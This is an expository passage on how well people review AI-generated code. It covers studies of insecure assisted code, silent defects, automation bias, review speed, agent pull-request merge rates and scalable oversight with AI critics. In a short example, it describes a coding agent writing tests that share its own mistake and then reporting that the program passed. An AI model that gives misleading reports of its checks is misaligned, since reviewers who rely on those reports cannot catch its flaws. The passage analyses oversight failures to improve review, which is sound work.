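The path task comes from an older experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Its participants were writing code, not reviewing someone else's, but anyone who accepts a suggestion has reviewed it in some sense. No flaws were planted. About two thirds of the 47 participants were undergraduates. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code, was available to 33 participants, and the other 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web.

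The table gives the share of answers that Perry and colleagues classed as fully secure.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in `/safedir` | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On the path task, the assistant often made a cruder version of GPT-4's mistake. It checked the first characters of the requested path without first converting the path to its full form, so the third path in the earlier table would have opened too. One participant asked the assistant to block files outside the folder and accepted a check of this kind. By 2024, GPT-4 could write a program that blocked the third path, and the remaining flaws were less obvious. This is only one example, but it shows how a better model can avoid the mistakes that a reviewer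 is most likely to test for.

Another participant wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code and submitted the code once the tests passed. The code worked, which was all the tests checked, but it was insecure. Someone who doesn't know what an attack would look like can test a program diligently without finding out whether it is secure.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code, should be read with caution. The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person's result shifts that group's percentages by 7 points. The rates of some mistakes did differ significantly between the groups. For example, 36% of the assisted group wrote database code that an attacker could hijack through typed input, compared with 7% of the others. But when Perry and colleagues controlled for background, such as security classes and years of programming,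 the assistant's effect wasn't statistically significant on any single task after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all the tasks together, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

They also found that on every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the path task, average trust in its ability to write secure code was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among people with secure ones, though only about four people gave secure answers. Trust may have made people check less, or people who knew little about security may have had no reason to doubt the code.

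Newer experiments have not reproduced the first finding. In the largest, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common security problems it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they are in the opposite direction to Perry's.

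The averages combine problems with very different results. Around 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those with Gemini. But roughly 95% of programs in both groups lacked adequate protection against forged requests, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser act on another site without the visitor's consent. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but Jost and colleagues found no significant benefit from earlier security experience.

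An older study of 58 students writing C also found little difference between those with and without an AI assistant. Sandoval (2026), one of its researchers, warns in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that "no worse" doesn't mean safe, because both groups wrote plenty of bugs. He adds that a single task in one language can't settle the question, and that the answer could be different for websites.

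The evidence for overconfidence has held up better, but it also applies to people working without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. They knew the researchers would assess security. On the harder task, Copilot raised the share who produced working code from 45% to 91%. None of the programs the researchers analysed was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

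After each task, the developers said whether they thought they had solved it securely. They said they had not in only 11 of 88 responses (3 of 44 with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it). The difference wasn't statistically significant. So most of these developers failed to recognise insecure code even when they had written it themselves, and their misses are hard to blame on persuasive AI output.

Every program for the simpler task had the same flaw. Each had to make an encrypted connection to a server, but none checked that the server's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, had the right server name on it. The connection works without that check, so a developer who looks only at the result sees nothing wrong.

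*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that participants trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. When the researchers returned to 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which a program could use an outdated encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing name checks.

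## Why do attentive and confident reviewers miss silent flaws?

The missing name checks in Mousavi and colleagues' study were silent defects, a kind of fault that worries experienced engineers. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did between receiving an agent's code and handing it over, so their data can show where the checking failed.

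### Two rounds with a coding agent

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate. Each worked through six short tasks in two rounds of three, and a coding agent wrote one function per task. In every round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly.

Participants had to get each solution through a set of automatic checks before submitting it. They could not see the checks, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reread the requirements. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done.

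Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they succeeded (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so it was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

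Beginner Python programmers fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the beginners' rate amounts to about two fixes in twelve attempts. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, at least when each person's ratings were compared with their own usual ones. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may make a person feel thorough.

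### Where the checking broke down

In the Billing task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled. Its program ignored refunds as if they were cancellations, when it should have subtracted them from the total. The invented amounts below show which tests could expose the fault.

| Charges for one member | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
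|---|---|---|
| Approved 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved 50, cancelled 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved 50, refunded 50 | 0 | 50 |

A reviewer who tries the cancelled charge may feel diligent for testing a special case, but the program handles cancellations correctly. Only a test with a refund gives a wrong total. The reviewer then has to notice that 50 is wrong, correct the refund logic and check the new version. Reading the code closely could also reveal the fault. Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect fixed it, the best result for any task.

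Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts at silent-defect tasks in this way. The 43 failures divide as follows:

- In 23, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.
- In 6, they relied on the required automatic checks alone.
- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.
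- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have shown them the defect. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 attempts where they did produce such evidence, and in 2 of the 36 where they didn't. The categories involve some judgement. A second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The gap in fix rates is large enough that it would remain even if a good many attempts were miscoded.

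The hardest defect was a single wrong character. In a task called Conflicts, the program had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that began at 10:00. Only one of 12 participants fixed this. Average confidence was nearly as high on Conflicts (4.08) as on Billing (4.50), although the success rate was 8% on Conflicts and 75% on Billing.

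### Trust in the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong instruction from the aid, or to overlook a problem because the aid gave no warning. A reviewer who approves defective code because the checks passed would be making the second mistake.

Psychologists measured this long before coding agents existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events as they happened, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

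Skitka's team had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. A warning like the one Dissanayake and colleagues gave about the automatic checks may therefore do little to change behaviour. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

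*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar result in medicine, from a study of 120 medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Correct software alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors the students overlooked, but when the software was wrong, they overlooked between 24.5% and 33.3% more errors than they did without it.

In the coding experiment, 6 of the 43 failures came from relying on the automatic checks alone. Some of the 23 generic cases probably also involved deferring to a machine, since asking the agent to check its own work is a form of deference. But the experiment had no condition with human-written code, so it can't rule out that participants would have missed the same defects in a colleague's work.

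Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, made that comparison with eye tracking. They gave 32 software practitioners four files written entirely by people and labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying which passages carried the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% on a complex passage, but their eyes moved in steps of the same length, which suggests that they read it no more closely. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the prompt with the code. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found, but the longer viewing times suggest that participants did not blindly trust AI, since blind trust would presumably have led them to look at labelled code for less time.

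The classic conditions for complacency were also mostly missing from the coding experiment. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people monitored an automated system during simulated flights. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had no second task, and their agent got two tasks in three wrong. But they had no gauge that would show them the problem, as a pilot does. To see a silent defect, a code reviewer has to work out which input would expose it.

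If misplaced trust were the main cause, people should fix more silent defects after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid the effect. But participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so the rate rose only slightly after it. If that effect had simply faded, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of dropping to 9%.

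Chance could account for much of this. The group with a correct task in between had only six people, and a simple test comparing 1 in 11 with 14 in 36 gives p ≈ 0.08. The study also reports an overall success rate of 40% after a visible failure, or 14 of 35, which is one more success than the 13 in the two groups. If the extra success belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double.

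### When faults are rare

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the target appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%.

It is natural to put this down to boredom, but much of it may be a change in how much evidence people want before they raise an alarm. Suppose every program gives a reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound programs follow a bell curve centred on 0, impressions of faulty ones a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects any program above a threshold $k$. The distance between the curves is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, and the choice of $k$ is the *criterion*. If a share $p$ of programs is faulty, the threshold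 that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

$$k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With half the programs faulty, $k$ is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of faults and rejects 16% of sound programs. With one program in ten faulty, $k$ rises to 2.1, and the reviewer misses 54% of faults and rejects only 2% of sound programs. The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort haven't changed. The reviewer now misjudges 7% of all programs, compared with 16% if the threshold had stayed at 1. Missing more than half of the faults is therefore the best policy here if a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, but in software one is often worse than the other.

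Real searchers behave roughly this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower. The shift was also greater when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which, with rare targets, mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

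*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes much of the tendency to miss rare targets to mind wandering, which made people slower as well as less accurate.

The same thing happens to people who label data for AI systems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority voting made this worse, because it reduces misses only if each voter recognises a cancerous cell more than half the time. In a separate test on a labelling platform, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the practice images, which came with feedback, showed a cancerous cell than when a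 fifth did. They also missed fewer when they gave a probability instead of answering yes or no.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation in the coding experiment, where a third of the solutions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. But participants didn't know that at the start, and they may have brought expectations from everyday work with agents that usually succeed. Seeing their first-round results would have corrected those expectations, and their improvement in the second round looks partly like a shift in criterion. When participants had produced revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Some also said that their results had made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone saw their results and there was no comparison group.

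Each kind of fault may also be rare, even where faults are common. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of crashes and very few wrongly merged timetables may likewise be more likely to miss a bad merge than a crash, though no one seems to have tested this with code.

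### Code that looks finished

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that having an agent write the code removes a safeguard. A programmer who doesn't understand a system usually can't make a working change to it, so their failure reveals the problem. A reviewer can approve a change that passes its tests without finding out whether they understood it. Language models also produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, so it lacks the clumsiness that might warn a reviewer. Spinellis bases this argument on general psychology, not an experiment.

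In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers spot errors in plausible code. They showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with an assertion for every function written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct, and any errors were the models' own mistakes. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but missed 51% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

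One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion compared the result to a list that kept duplicates from the first input. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion checks for [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

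About half of the assertions were wrong, so rarity did not cause these misses. The programmers' sensitivity was about 0.6, compared with 2 for the invented reviewer in the bell-curve example. They leaned towards acceptance, but mainly they had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. More experienced programmers did no better, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

Plain-English explanations of assertions didn't help programmers overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation. They were also more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). This is fairly direct evidence that something easy to read can raise confidence without improving judgement. In the coding experiment, passing checks and tidy code may have had the same effect, which would explain why confidence stayed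 high on all six tasks while success ranged from 8% to 75%. It would not explain why success varied so much, because the code had passed its checks on every task.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

A test is useful if it could fail when the program is wrong. Suppose a program fails on 20% of the inputs that matter. Five tests chosen independently of the program have a $1 - 0.8^5$ = 67% chance of finding at least one failure. If the tests all come from the inputs that the program's author had in mind, even fifty of them may have no chance of finding one.

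With a coding agent, this can happen in several ways. The supplied example shows the ordinary case, which the agent has usually handled. A reviewer who reads the code first may think of tests that follow its logic. An agent that treats refunds as a kind of cancellation may write a test for Billing that expects a total of 50, then report that the program passed. One participant in the coding experiment had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Another noticed that the supplied example left out a requirement about upper and lower case, wrote a test for it and found that the program failed.

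This mechanism fits the results of the coding experiment better than the others. It explains how people could be busy, attentive and confident and still miss the defect, and why success depended so heavily on producing the right evidence. But the 23 generic cases combine people who reran an old example with people who asked the agent to check, so we can't tell from them how often the agent repeated its own misunderstanding. To find out, researchers could compare tests written by the agent that wrote the code with tests written from the requirements by someone who had never seen the code.

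### Does longer review find the flaw?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of this difference is a result of finding the defect. Time was measured until participants handed over the solution, so the 10.8 minutes include repairing the defect and checking the repair. The averages therefore don't show that reviewers should take twice as long.

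Comparing tasks also makes it less likely that time alone explains the failures. The 12 people who worked on the silent defect in Conflicts took an average of 8.7 minutes, and 11 of them failed. Billing had an easier defect, and the average there was 6.1 minutes. Even if the three people who failed at Billing had spent no time on it, the nine who succeeded would have averaged at most 8.2 minutes, including repairs, which is still less than the Conflicts average.

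Kaufman and Murali's timings are easier to interpret, because their participants had nothing to repair. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They could still have become suspicious first and then spent longer checking. In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each and judged an assertion wrong 29 times. They had worked through a counterexample in 18 of those cases, and in 14 of the 18 they did so to confirm a doubt they already had.

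Studies of visual search disagree about whether slowing people down helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Forcing slower responses failed, while adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked but increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in criterion. Whether more time helps may depend on the kind of error. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a longer look might catch them, but miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. A silent defect seems closer to a hard-to-see target, since a person who hasn't thought of trying a refund may still not think of it with another ten minutes.

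An experiment could separate the effects of review time and suspicion by assigning both at random. Half of the reviewers would have to spend exactly five minutes on each program, and the other half exactly ten. Within each group, half would be told before each review that the program had failed in use, and the rest would be told nothing. Reviewers would report faults without repairing them and record when they first suspected one. Some of the programs would have to be sound, because a warning may lead people to reject more programs whether or not they are faulty.

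If extra time alone helps reviewers find flaws, the ten-minute reviewers should catch more of them even without a warning. If suspicion helps, the warned reviewers should catch more in the same five minutes without rejecting many more sound programs. If extra time helps only the warned reviewers, then people need a reason to doubt the code before they can use the time well. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the experiment would need about 190 independent reviews of faulty programs, each of which would count towards both comparisons. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 reviews of faulty programs, from 36 people.

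## What happens when AI output outgrows the time to check it?

The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment reviewed one function at a time. But a coding agent can write thousands of lines in the time a person takes to read a few hundred. When that happens, some flaws get through because nobody has read the lines they are on.

### Reading and noticing

A simple model splits the chance of catching a flaw into two parts:

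$$P(\text{catch}) = \text{share of the output read carefully} \times \text{chance of noticing a flaw that is read}$$

Suppose a reviewer has one hour, which is enough to read 400 lines carefully, and notices 60% of the flaws in the lines they read. In a 400-line change, the chance of catching any given flaw is 60%. In a 2,000-line change, the reviewer reads a fifth of the lines, so the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.

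If both changes have one flaw per 200 lines, the reviewer finds an average of 1.2 flaws in either one, which leaves 0.8 in the small change and 8.8 in the large one. Splitting the large change into five small ones makes no difference in this model if the reviewer still has only an hour for all five.

A reviewer who reads everything will still often miss something when there are many flaws. If a reviewer catches each of ten flaws 90% of the time, the chance of catching all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. That 90% is generous for one person. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), an article about spreadsheet errors, estimates that even several rounds of code inspection find only about 90% of errors. The 35% assumes that the misses are independent. If one blind spot hides either all ten flaws or none, the chance of catching all ten could be as high as 90%, but the reviewer would still miss one flaw on average.

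The model overestimates the chance of catching flaws that depend on distant parts of a program. Suppose one function returns a price in cents and another treats it as dollars. A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the code has about a 4% chance of reading both functions, so the chance of catching the flaw is 2.4%, not 12%. The other part may also be outside the change under review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents often write new helper functions that duplicate ones elsewhere in the project. A reviewer can discover the duplication only by searching for the existing ones or already knowing about them.

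The model's estimate is too low for reviewers who know where to look. If the 400 lines they choose contain 70% of the flaws, the chance of catching a flaw in the 2,000-line change rises from 12% to 42%. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) describes inspectors whose checklists directed them to particular parts of the code. By reading the other parts faster, they covered about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments, and still found a reasonable number of defects compared with an earlier study.

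The noticing rate isn't fixed either, since it varies with attention and suspicion. The model also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer with too much to read will skim all 2,000 lines instead of stopping after 400.

### What happens when inspectors speed up

Software engineers have studied this since the 1970s through formal inspections, in which people read code at a measured pace and record the errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises two studies, by Basili and Perricone and by Russell, that compared inspections at different speeds. The last column of the table multiplies speed by the error rate.

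| Study | Lines per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Russell's results fit the model closely. Inspectors who worked five times as fast found about the same number of errors per hour, so errors found per line fell by 78%, close to the 80% the model predicts. Skimming all the code therefore found about as many errors as reading a fifth of it carefully. Basili and Perricone's results fit less well. Tripling the speed from 50 to 150 lines an hour reduced the errors found per line by only a quarter, but going from 150 to 200 halved the remaining rate.

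These figures count the errors inspectors found, not the share they caught, because nobody knew the total. Inspectors may also slow down when code is full of errors, which would produce the same pattern even if speed had no effect on detection.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed part of this problem by analysing two sets of 371 and 246 programs, whose developers had recorded their own reviews and defects. Review speed still had a significant effect after they accounted for developers' ability and other factors. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. The invented reviewer, who notices 60% of flaws at 400 lines an hour, does rather well by that standard.

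*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers at one organisation found 14% of the defects when checking their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while colleagues inspecting it at a little over 200 found 68%. If speed were the only difference, and the catch rate were inversely proportional to it, the faster review would have found about 19% (68% × 200/700). That is close to the actual 14%, but developers may also be worse than their colleagues at seeing their own mistakes.

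Change size matters for the same reason. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which presents results from a vendor of review tools, recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, 400 at most, and fewer than 500 lines an hour. Conley notes in a blog post that reviewers in that study found roughly the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the change, as the model predicts. Smaller pieces may have a further advantage, since Barnard and Price, cited in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller.

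Reviewers become less diligent as they go, so the usual rule limits an inspection to two hours. At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change would need five sessions.

For documents, the recommended pace is much slower. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best inspection rate at about one 300-word page an hour. At that rate, a 6,000-word report would take 20 hours, and each passage of nearly 4,000 words in Wen and colleagues' reading task would take about 13 hours instead of three minutes. Someone answering one question about a story doesn't need to examine every sentence, but someone approving a long AI-written report may need to. The guideline is for finding defects in software documents, so it only roughly indicates how many errors readers would miss in an AI-written report at a given speed.

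### How much agents write

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. By September 2026, agents were writing an average of 55.3% of the lines that developers committed (saved to the project's history). In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding, and in 25% the human wrote all of it. Over eight months, vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50%.

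Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits, and users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. In vibe-coding sessions, the share was 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean better code or less scrutiny.

A code scanner flagged 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all the code and 0.15 when both contributed. The scanner's warnings are unconfirmed, and people may use agents for different kinds of work than they do themselves. The rate across all commits was 0.13. If that figure pools all the lines, only a few per cent of them were vibe-coded, so a handful of projects could have had a large effect on the vibe-coding rate.

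The developers in the sample chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project, so the sample probably overstates how much code agents write for a typical developer.

Agents can produce more code without making each pull request, or proposed change, larger. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were smaller than people's, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in lines changed. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether agents' or people's pull requests are larger. The number of changes may therefore strain reviewers more than the length of each one. In the model, five 400-line changes in an hour are as bad as one 2,000-line change.

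### What an unrevised merge means

Reviewers in many projects merge agents' work without asking for changes, as one might expect if they were overwhelmed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no sign that a reviewer had prompted a revision or added a correction. Every pull request had at least one human comment, so none had been entirely ignored.

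But a careful reviewer also leaves good code alone. Suppose a share $s$ of the merged changes was sound when submitted, and reviewers caught and corrected a share $c$ of the faulty ones. If they revised nothing else, the unrevised share is

$$u = s + (1-s)(1-c).$$

If 80% of changes are merged without revision, it could be that 80% of the changes are sound and reviewers catch every faulty one. The figure would be the same if 60% were sound and reviewers caught half the faulty ones, or if only 20% were sound and they caught a quarter. Merge records alone can't show which of these is true.

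Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, matched 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had made without it. Among those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. Merging without revision was therefore common in both groups, though slightly less so for Claude Code.

A developer may also have corrected the agent before opening the pull request. The objections that Baumann and colleagues recorded came up during coding sessions, so someone studying only the finished pull request wouldn't see them.

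The absence of outside comments is more worrying. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had made with an agent received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those made without an agent. The share was under 2% for pull requests that agents submitted from their own accounts. Peralta and colleagues' similar figure, 79.1%, measures something different. When a person submits an agent's work, others may assume that the person has already checked it. Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people use agents for easier tasks, but they did not test it.

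Project policy also affects these figures. *LGTM!* (Branco, Canelas and colleagues, 2026) found that projects tend to automatically merge either all agent pull requests or none, that mature projects favour merging none automatically, and that the automatically merged changes are smaller and more focused. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects that had previously merged over 90% of agents' pull requests accepted 84% of agents' fixes for slow code, while those that had merged at most 40% accepted 33%. A merge may therefore reflect a project's habits more than how carefully someone read the change.

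Much of this evidence comes from pull requests made in 2025, before the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues observed. A better test would track what happens to the code later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that after merging, developers changed agents' code less often than human-written code, but their changes to it were more often corrections. Fewer changes could mean that the code is better or that fewer people are working on it.

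### Leaked credentials

A leaked credential, such as a password or access key left in the code, is a good test of whether anyone read the relevant line, because a reader can usually recognise one without knowing much about the rest of the program. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched 4,022 agent pull requests for security problems, using AI models and manual checks. They found 74 genuine credentials and report that existing review, human and automated, missed 81.1% of them before merging. With only 74 cases, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points.

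The 81.1% corresponds to 60 credentials that nobody reported. A chart on Sakib and colleagues' poster labels these 60 "silently removed", so someone may have noticed some of them and removed them without comment, in which case the true miss rate would be lower. Automated tools made all 14 recorded reports. People may also have seen some of the credentials, but these reports give no evidence that human reviewers were catching them.

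People had introduced 67.6% of the credentials. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found hard-coded credentials in a smaller share of agent pull requests (0.9%) than human ones (2.2%). The leaks are therefore evidence of weak checking in projects that use agents, not that agents are especially prone to leaking credentials.

### What reviewers say about their capacity

Surveys suggest that checking agents' work takes considerable effort and often delays delivery. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the sample doesn't represent all developers.

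CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for a larger survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the technology publication LeadDev. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. The last figure conflicts with the studies that found agents' pull requests no larger than people's, but those studies used public projects, and respondents may have been comparing today's pull requests with those from before they had AI.

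If developers open 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, reviewers face 56% more lines. If reviewers previously had just enough time to read everything carefully and get no extra hours, they can now read only 64% of the lines carefully, and the chance of catching a flaw falls from 60% to 38%. They find the same number of flaws as before but miss about 2.4 times as many.

Kerner also cites a survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. Reviewers can concentrate on the riskiest parts, or choose a few changes for deep review, but 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

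In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. So a team can review nearly all its AI-generated code but read much of it only partially. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that escape into finished products, so most would have no direct measure of whether faster review was letting more flaws through.

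GitHub, which sells coding agents and automated review, offers a ten-minute plan for reviewing an agent's pull request. The plan sets aside about three minutes to follow the most important piece of logic from input to output. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can carefully read about 33 lines in ten minutes, so the plan depends on the reviewer choosing the right ones.

People also have to check what an agent does while it writes code. It may ask permission to run a command or read a file, and a bad command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

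## How much do AI critics, tests and debate help human evaluators?

*Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. Many of these methods use one AI system to help check another. They address different limits on the reviewer, such as time and expertise. For example, a critic that points to a suspicious line saves searching for a reviewer who has time to read only a fifth of a change, but does little for one who can't tell whether the suspicion is justified.

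### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested AI critics on summaries. People were asked to list every fault in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Half of the people also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Nobody had a time limit, and people with critiques took slightly longer because they wrote more. So the critiques probably helped by showing people what to look for, not by saving time.

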